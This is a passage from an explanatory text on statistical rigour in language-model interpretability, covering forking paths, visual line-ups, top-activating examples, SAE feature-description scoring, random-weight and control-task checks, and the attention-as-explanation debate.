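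Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described the score axis on explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of display. People who felt they understood the displays tended to read them more accurately. Those with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) suggests that experience changes how people use a tool more than how well they read it. In the study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers. The experts formed hypotheses early and consulted SHAP selectively, while the novices let its plots guide their exploration, which made them more likely to over-rely on it. On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices scored 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups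 this small. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

All of these participants worked with tables. In the master's thesis *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) instead watched eight practitioners look for the causes of bad output from language models that summarise or simplify text. They began with an ordinary evaluation of the model, then compared different samples, metrics and interpretability outputs instead of trusting any single one. This is more careful than much of what Kaur and colleagues saw. However, the practitioners often couldn't tell what a method revealed or what to do with its output, which limited how far they got. Beekman measured workload and user experience but not whether the diagnoses were correct, so we don't know how often these practitioners saw patterns that weren't there.

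### The garden of forking paths

A researcher who runs only one test may feel safe from the problem of many comparisons. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this is wrong. An analysis involves many choices, including which cases to leave out, which groups to compare and where to set a cutoff. Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Write y for the data, φ for the full set of choices and T for the result of the test. Gelman and Loken distinguish three situations:

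- T(y; φ): the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have made different choices if the data had been different.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best one.

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers who know they didn't run many tests ran a single test whose details depended on the data. Researchers in this position tend to assume that they fixed their choices in advance.

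One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, which found that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The study combined the two colours, but a result for pink alone would also have fit the theory. It defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared these with all other days. Another study, in the same journal and year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but note that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones.

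The same thing can easily happen with neuron 287. Suppose that it has nothing to do with noun phrases, and that a test on any one kind of text has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a link. The researcher plots its activations on news, fiction, recipes and chat logs. The difference between noun phrases and other words looks clearest in the recipes. This seems reasonable, since recipes are full of short noun phrases, so the researcher runs a single test on the recipes. But the researcher would have found an equally good reason to test the news if the news had stood out. The chance of a false discovery is therefore the chance that at least one of the four would have passed:

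1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185.

This is the same as if the researcher had run all four tests and reported the best.

A p-value depends on what would have happened with other data. Researchers therefore have to give it up if they argue that a paper should report what the data showed, even if different data would have led to a different paper. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with that argument. Gelman and Loken also say that forking paths would not be a huge problem where effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. Some findings about language models are like this. For example, no plausible set of choices could have produced Luger and colleagues' result for foreign cities from noise.

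Visual tools make it easier to miss the analysis choices one is making. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) applies the idea of forking paths to visual exploration, where a user can divide a dataset in hundreds of ways within minutes. In LSTMVis, users make such a choice whenever they change the phrase or the threshold, and they see the result immediately.

### The line-up

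Holding back new data deals with forking paths, but the researcher must first turn a visual impression into a precise claim. The line-up tests the impression directly. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) borrowed the idea from police work, where a witness has to pick the suspect out of a row of similar people.

The analyst first generates 19 "null" datasets, in which the pattern can arise only by chance. To test whether housing costs are related to climate across American cities, for example, Buja and colleagues shuffled the housing costs among the cities. A program then plots the real dataset and the 19 null ones in the same style, with the real plot in a random position. A viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern beyond chance, the viewer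 has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05.

The viewer doesn't have to say in advance what to look for. Clusters, curves and outliers all count, because the null plots could have shown them too. The method therefore suits exploration, where the interesting feature is often unexpected.

More viewers can make the result stronger. If each of five viewers has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least three of them pick it is

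10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

For at least two of the five, the chance is about 0.023, and for at least one it is 0.23.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because people tend to find the same things odd. Even when the real plot contains no pattern, it may by chance be the oddest of the 20. If all five viewers always agreed, they would all pick it 1 time in 20, and the extra four would add no evidence. Giving each viewer a fresh set of null plots would barely help in this extreme case. The real plot stays the same, so the chance that three or more viewers pick it would still be about 1 in 25. The true chance that at least three of the five pick it therefore lies between 0.0012 and 0.05.

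The number of plots matters as well. In *Map Line-ups*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) ask readers to find the real map of cancer deaths in Texas among five simulated ones. They describe a correct choice as formal statistical evidence that the deaths follow a spatial pattern, but a reader who guesses has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. The method can work well with enough plots and viewers. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) compared it with conventional tests in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* and found that it performed about as well.

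Buja and colleagues also propose a "Rorschach" protocol, in which an analyst looks at a series of null plots without knowing whether the plot of the real data is among them. The analyst's false alarm rate is the share of null plots in which they report a discovery. In language-model research, annotators have also found patterns in random sentences.

### Using a line-up on a language model

An embedding plot shows each word or phrase as a point, with similar internal representations close together. Strobelt and colleagues saw noun phrases and verb phrases fall into separate regions of one such plot, and a line-up could test that pattern. The researcher would keep the points where they are, shuffle the "noun phrase" and "verb phrase" labels 19 times to make 19 new plots, and ask people who haven't seen the original to pick the odd one out of the 20.

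If the method that draws the plot also uses the labels, the researcher has to run it again for every shuffle. Buja and colleagues give an example with measurements of 3,571 genes in 72 leukaemia patients. With so many genes and so few patients, a method that searches for the view that best separates two types of leukaemia can find some separation even between random groups. The same can happen with a language model's activations when there are many neurons and few examples.

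Attention maps are harder because it is less clear what a null map should look like. Shuffling the attention weights at random would make the real map easy to spot just because many heads attend to the previous word or the first one. A better approach is to run the same head on 19 other sentences of the same length and draw each map over the words of the original sentence. The viewer then sees one sentence 20 times, once with its own map. If the head responds only to the positions of words, the real map should not stand out.

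A correct choice shows only that the null hypothesis is probably wrong. The real labels in the embedding plot might stand out only because of the articles, and the head in the attention map might respond to punctuation. Shuffling labels also assumes that the examples are interchangeable, which is false when many phrases resemble each other because they come from the same document. If viewers don't pick the real plot, the pattern may still exist but be too faint to see.

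In interpretability, a line-up is most likely to go wrong because the researcher chose the real plot for being striking. If someone looks through the maps of 144 attention heads and puts the most striking one in a line-up with 19 ordinary null maps, viewers may well pick it even if none of the heads' attention depends on the words. To make the comparison fair, each null map would also have to be the most striking of 144. It is usually simpler to keep the head and draw its map for a new sentence that nobody has looked at. The researcher who found the pattern should also leave the judging to others, since Buja and colleagues allow analysts to act as their own viewer only once, before they have seen the real plot.

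## What hand-picked examples can and cannot show

Researchers hand-pick most of the neurons, attention maps and sentences in a paper's figures because they find them striking. Whether this does any harm depends on the claim each example has to support.

### Four uses of an example

An example can prove that something occurs. Karpathy and colleagues' picture of their quotation neuron is good evidence that a network trained only to predict the next character can contain such a neuron. They had hundreds of neurons to choose from, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, because one such neuron is enough.

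An example can also refute a universal claim. Luger and colleagues dropped their idea about teams and players after a single case, that of Jason Kidd and the Nets. A counterexample is valid even if the researcher's search for it was biased. However, few claims about language models are universal. A single exception can't refute a claim such as "Neuron 287 usually responds to noun phrases", because that requires counting how often the claim holds.

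Third, an example can illustrate a measured result. Printing one of Luger and colleagues' 185 sentences with a foreign city helps readers see what they measured, but the evidence is the count. A badly chosen example may mislead readers about the typical case without changing the measured 98%.

Hand-picked examples are poor support for a general claim, such as that neuron 287 detects noun phrases. Suppose a paper shows six noun phrases that activate the neuron, and we want to know whether it activates on 95% of noun phrases or only 60%. If the researcher drew the six at random, the chance that all six activate it is 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74 at the higher rate and 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05 at the lower one, so the examples favour the higher rate by about 16 to 1. If the researcher instead looked through 100 noun phrases and picked six that activate it, the examples don't help us choose between the rates, because at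 either rate there would almost certainly be six to find.

The figure in the paper would look the same in both cases. To judge how strongly the six phrases support the claim, the reader needs to know the sampling rule, which must choose examples regardless of whether they fit the claim. The other uses don't need a sampling rule because they don't depend on how often the pattern occurs.

A paper can easily move from one claim to another while showing the same picture, even though each claim needs a different sample. "This neuron was on inside these quotation marks" describes one passage. "This neuron tracks quotations" is a general claim about passages, and "networks like this one develop quotation neurons" is a general claim about networks.

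### How often researchers have relied on anecdotes

The best count of how often papers rely on anecdotal evidence comes from explainable AI, the wider field of methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 33% evaluated their method with anecdotal evidence alone, which usually means a few individual examples that look reasonable. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with human users. The share relying only on anecdotes fell over the period.

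These papers cover images and tables as well as text, and the count stops in 2020, so it is weak evidence of the current rate in language-model research. The count may also make the quantitative papers look better than they were. In 73 of them, the researchers measured only one property of the explanations, often how well they agreed with what people expect.

Agreement with expectations also makes a hand-picked example convincing, but it is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. If a salience map of a film review highlights "great", it looks right whether or not the model relied on that word. If the map highlights "the", the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model relies on an uninformative word. Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring plausibility and correctness separately, since a reader can't tell these cases apart by looking at the map.

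### The sentiment neuron

Good evidence for one claim can also be mistaken for evidence of a larger one. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text (usually one character). They then used labelled reviews to train a probe, a classifier that told positive reviews from negative ones by the neurons' final values. One neuron stood out for how much it contributed to the probe's classifications.

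This neuron's final values on IMDB film reviews formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. The network was trained without sentiment labels.

The paper also shows the neuron's value at each character of six reviews, coloured green for positive and red for negative. Radford and colleagues picked the six at random from a set of 100 "high contrast" reviews, so the pictures show the neuron at its clearest. This selection does little harm, because the pictures illustrate an accuracy that the researchers had measured on the full test set. The researchers also fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text. At +1 the network generated positive reviews, and at −1 it generated negative ones, although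 some of the negative ones contained positive sentences such as "Great little item."

So far, the evidence fits the claims. But Radford and colleagues also took the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% to suggest that this one neuron holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because the comparison doesn't measure how well the other 4,095 neurons do without it.

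Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, supplied the missing comparison. They retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron on four sets of reviews:

| Neurons the classifier could use | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
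| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, and on the Stanford data accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. Much information about sentiment clearly lies outside that neuron, although comparing 100 neurons with one would be an unfair way to decide which single neuron is best.

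Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the model relies on the neuron when it predicts text. The reviews the model wrote with the neuron's value held fixed are better evidence on that point, and they suggest that the neuron influences what the model writes.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found a weakness that the coloured reviews don't suggest. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test text in the Stanford data, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The neurons' final values seem to reflect the sentiment of the most recent words more than the sentiment of the whole text. Averaging each neuron's values over the text instead kept accuracy at about 89%.

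Later research looked beyond single neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons and can therefore include information spread over many of them. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in a range of models, and its interventions confirmed that this direction affects the models' behaviour.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

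Researchers could check the sentiment neuron against thousands of labelled reviews. More often there are no labels, so they interpret a neuron by reading the examples that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that this method can give a clear answer that changes completely when the examples are drawn from different text.

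BERT adds a special marker to the start of each sentence. The model's last layer produces 768 numbers for this marker, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as the activation of one neuron and looked for the sentences that activated each neuron most.

In the first dataset, 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to this way of phrasing a question.

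The researchers then tried 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. The top sentences began with dates and described events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described characters taking out objects, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have reached a confident answer, but the answer would have depended on which dataset they used.

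To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia, and set up a blinded annotation. Each annotator saw ten sentences at a time and recorded whether they shared a pattern, which could be a topic, a word or a structure. The ten sentences were either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not which of these three kinds of set they were looking at. Two people judged each set:

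| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% (20 of 25) | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% (27 of 33) | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% (4 of 29) | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found few patterns in random sentences, which suggests that the top-activating sentences really did have things in common. But the top sentences for random directions, which weight all 768 numbers arbitrarily, contained patterns just as often as the top sentences for neurons. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special. The patterns also changed with the corpus. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

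One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's activations with high accuracy. The Quora questions that activate neuron 221 most strongly can therefore be very different from the sentences in novels that do.

Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other, even though the direction may not represent what they share. To check this, the researchers compared the top sentences with their nearest neighbours in BERT's full set of activations. The overlap was greater for sets with a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for sets without one (0.010). This difference supports the explanation, but both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, so the result doesn't show how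 much of the illusion the explanation accounts for.

The remaining cause is the annotators themselves. Some found far more patterns than others, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

Unusual sentences also fill a large share of the lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of questions that differed most from the rest took up 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But these outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

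The study also found evidence that BERT's neurons carry some stable information. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a common word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance, which would produce such a result for about one pair in 13 million if the groups were in random order. But most of the trends found in one corpus did not hold in all four.

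Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. They used only one model and one way of summarising sentences, and they checked earlier layers only informally, so their exact percentages may not hold for current models.

### Why top-activating examples mislead without any hand-picking

A program chose the sentences for neuron 221 by sorting them by activation, which left the researcher no freedom to hand-pick them. But this method selects only the extremes, so it is the wrong way to support a claim about what a neuron usually responds to.

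Suppose that neuron 287 is active on 10,000 words in a corpus. The 100 strongest activations are all in noun phrases, but only 30% of the other 9,900 are. The top 20 examples would therefore all be in noun phrases, although only 31% of all the words that activate the neuron are. If the researcher instead sorted the activations by strength, split them into ten groups of equal size, and drew ten examples at random from each, about 31 of the 100 examples would be in noun phrases, and the researcher would look for a better description.

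Even this sample can't show how many noun phrases don't activate the neuron. To find that out, the researcher needs noun phrases chosen without regard to the neuron's activation.

Even the examples in a dataset that activate a neuron most may fall far short of the strongest activation it can reach. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used optimisation to construct artificial inputs that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. On average, the most activating real word reached about 3% of the activation that these inputs produced. They conclude that naming a neuron after its top word is unlikely to capture what it encodes. The result is less relevant to the neuron's everyday behaviour, because the artificial inputs don't resemble any word and would never occur in ordinary use.

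In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) measured what wider sampling adds for features from sparse autoencoders. They had a language model describe more than 500 features, using 40 examples for each. They then tested each description on 100 passages in which the feature was inactive and 100 in which it was active, ten from each of ten bands of activation strength.

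Descriptions written from the top examples were concise and specific. They were good at excluding inactive passages but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more of these, but some became too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden the failure to capture weaker ones. A researcher probably needs both samples, the top examples to suggest a specific hypothesis and the wider sample to see how far it extends.

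Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how meaning fades as activations get weaker, without using written descriptions. They showed a person five short passages, four of which activated the same feature at about the same strength, and asked which one did not activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the strongest activations. The researchers were the judges, though they didn't know which range of activation strength the passages came from. The model they studied was small.

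In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, a reader could only guess which passage was the odd one out. When one weak example was placed among four of the strongest, a language model found it 51% of the time, so for at least some features the top examples differ from the weak ones in more than strength.

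### Testing written descriptions of neurons

A one-sentence summary of the examples is a claim that other people can test. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. They then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activation at each word from the description alone, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

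Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8, a level only 0.6% of the neurons reached. They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. They then built new sentences containing matching words and searched a large corpus for other words that activated the neuron.

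The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the words that activated them fit those descriptions. For example, one neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate.

The scores could be so high because of the passages behind them. GPT-4 made its predictions on ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but the error only shows up if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is

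1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005,

so 99.5% of the time the description could get a perfect score. To find the error, a tester has to look for passages with "2001" on purpose.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affected the output. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of selected neurons with the values they had for a different year. If those neurons carried the year, the answer should change to match. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect. But they found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the output as predicted.

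These results are about the 2023 version of GPT-4 and about neurons, which are harder to describe than sparse autoencoder features. Current descriptions are probably better, but a score based on the strongest activations and a few random passages can still miss errors in the same way.

### Scoring feature descriptions in 2025 and 2026

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers normally have one language model describe each feature and another score the description. Four kinds of score are common:

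| Score | What the scoring model has to do | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activation at every word | Errors on rare words, as with "2001" |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the feature | Which word is responsible |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked words fit the description | Whether the context is right |
| Intervention | Judge how well the description fits text that the model writes with the feature turned up | Which inputs activate the feature |

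Intervention scores are useful because some features are easier to describe by the output they cause than by the input that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Google's Gemma 2 model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. *From Input to Output* (2026) likewise scores descriptions on both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs that change when researchers stimulate it. *FADE* (2025) found that methods built around a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions, so it combines four.

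Many researchers now sample the whole range of activations when they write and score descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model examples from every band of activation strength and documents in which the feature is inactive. The scoring model then uses the description to predict which band each of 50 documents came from. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests descriptions on 50 passages that activate the feature, drawn from ten bands, and 50 random passages.

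But random passages can make the test too easy. If a feature responds only to bread recipes, the description "food" will exclude nearly all random text and score well. *SAEExplainer* (2026) makes the comparison harder by asking people to read a description and choose between a text that activates the feature and a similar text that doesn't. They don't know which method wrote the description. However, the active texts all have high activations, so this test doesn't check whether the description fits texts that activate the feature more weakly.

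The way a program prepares the examples can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The passages that activated a feature were nearly always centred on the word with the highest activation, so the marked words almost always included the middle one. In the inactive passages they almost never did. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without reading the description, was right 97.9% of the time. The language models that did read the description were right 83.8% of the time. (Both figures give active and inactive passages equal weight.)

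Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the inactive passages were instead in random positions, the rule would be right 88.0% of the time, which is no longer a clear win. But a rule that counted the marks and ignored their positions was still right 96.9% of the time.

The language models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely followed the middle word in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also compared one model's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored passages and on passages cut at random points. The scores were lower on the new passages, but the two rankings of the features were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73. On the new passages, the real descriptions scored 0.331 on average, while descriptions shuffled among the features scored 0.013. So the scores do carry some information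 about the descriptions, but an accuracy of 84% is little evidence that a description is good when a rule that ignores it can do better.

Chen found a mistake in delphi, the public scoring software that Paulo and colleagues released. For every feature, 10 of the 50 test passages had also been used to write the description, so a fifth of the test data was not held out.

Even a sound score may not be stable enough to rank features. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features at a time in two language models, varying one step of the process in each experiment. In the smaller model, the random draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Average scores hardly changed, but individual features' scores did. On three of the four measures tested, including simulation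 and detection, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as they would by chance.

Detection was the most stable measure overall. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when the researchers only reworded the descriptions, although Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. Some of the differences between corpora may be real, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text. But that explanation is less plausible for two collections of general web text, and van der Ben and colleagues saw similar instability there.

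Papers often display the features with the highest scores. If the ranking depends mostly on which passages the program drew, the displayed features were selected partly by luck, and their scores will tend to fall on new passages. A researcher who wants to show the ten best features can avoid this inflation by reporting their scores on held-out passages.

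## Comparing a pattern with random controls

Testing a pattern on new sentences guards against coincidence, but a method can also produce the same pattern on every new sentence for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. For example, annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. Researchers check for such cases with a control, a comparison case in which the claimed effect should be absent. For a claim about what a model has learned, the obvious control is an untrained model. If the method shows the same pattern there, the pattern is not evidence of learning.

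To make a random control model, the researcher keeps the network's design but replaces its trained numerical settings (its weights) with random numbers. The researcher then repeats the analysis on this model. Anything it finds there must come from the input, the network's design or the analysis itself.

### Salience maps from networks with random weights

This test became well known through image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and randomised its weights one block at a time, starting from the output. After each step they redrew the salience maps, which mark pixels in an image instead of words in a text. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change as the randomisation erases that learning.

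Maps made from plain gradients changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, stayed the same even when every weight was random. Two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", gave mixed results. In their maps of a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

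The bird is still visible because both methods multiply the gradient by the input image, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still shows the bird's outline. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the salience maps.

In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

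Something similar could happen with text if a method multiplies each word's gradient by the numbers that represent the word, because words with large numbers will tend to stand out even when the gradients are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks on image and text classifiers. On images, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

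A failed check may also reflect the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps marked the object that mattered to each network and differed from the maps of a random network. When an image contains only one object, a map that marks it looks right whatever the network has learned, so the check has less of a difference to detect between trained and random networks.

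### Random labels for probes

A probe may be accurate because the classifier has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. High accuracy could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech, or that its activations only identify the word and the probe has memorised each word's usual tag.

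To measure memorisation, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "harbour" might always be a preposition. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

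A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

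Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word representations but had random weights in the layers that combine words. The linear probe gave these results:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

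The probe is only slightly more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained network, but its lower score on random tags shows that words are harder to identify from the second layer. To reach similar accuracy, the probe must be relying more on something else, which Hewitt and Liang take to be grammatical information that ELMo learned. A researcher who compared only accuracy might instead conclude that the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech.

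The table also shows a weakness of selectivity. The score on random tags varies by more than ten points even though the probe is the same in every row, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after testing its own method, which scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can mean that the probe memorises well or that the activations make words easy to identify. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes trained on the same activations.

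Researchers can adapt the random labels to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether an internal state from the model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

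The same idea would help test whether neuron 287 tracks noun phrases or just responds to words soon after "the" or "a". The researcher can shuffle the noun-phrase labels only among words at the same distance from the last article. This preserves the relationship between the labels and that distance, so the neuron's activity should match the real labels better than the shuffled ones only if the neuron responds to something besides distance from the article.

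### Attention weights that leave the answer unchanged

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) kept the trained model and randomised only its attention weights. They argued that if the weights on a film review explain why the model called it negative, then very different weights should change the model's answer.

Jain and Wallace's main models were recurrent networks with one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of the network's states across the words. On one review, the model gave "waste" a high weight and produced a score of 0.01 (strongly negative). They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words typically changed the score by only 0.006. In other texts too, they could very often find different weights that barely changed the output. The attention weights also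 correlated only modestly with gradient-based measures of word importance. On IMDB reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that had no recurrent network.

The simpler model's result suggests part of the reason. A recurrent network's state at "was" also contains information about other words in the review, so the attention layer can average almost any of the states and still capture the review's meaning.

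Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, after detaching the attention layer from the rest of the network. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and many sets of 179 weights will produce the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding another explanation does not make the original one wrong.

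Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran controls that Jain and Wallace's paper lacked. When they gave every word equal weight, the F1 score of a model that sorted news articles by topic fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) That model hardly needed attention, so it was a poor test of whether attention weights explain predictions. A model that looked for diabetes in hospital notes fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained the same model from eight different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied considerably between runs, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights for those patients.

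Their last comparison began with a fairer opponent, a complete model trained to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. They succeeded in training such models, although the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees every word on its own, without its neighbours, and measured how well that network did:

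| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
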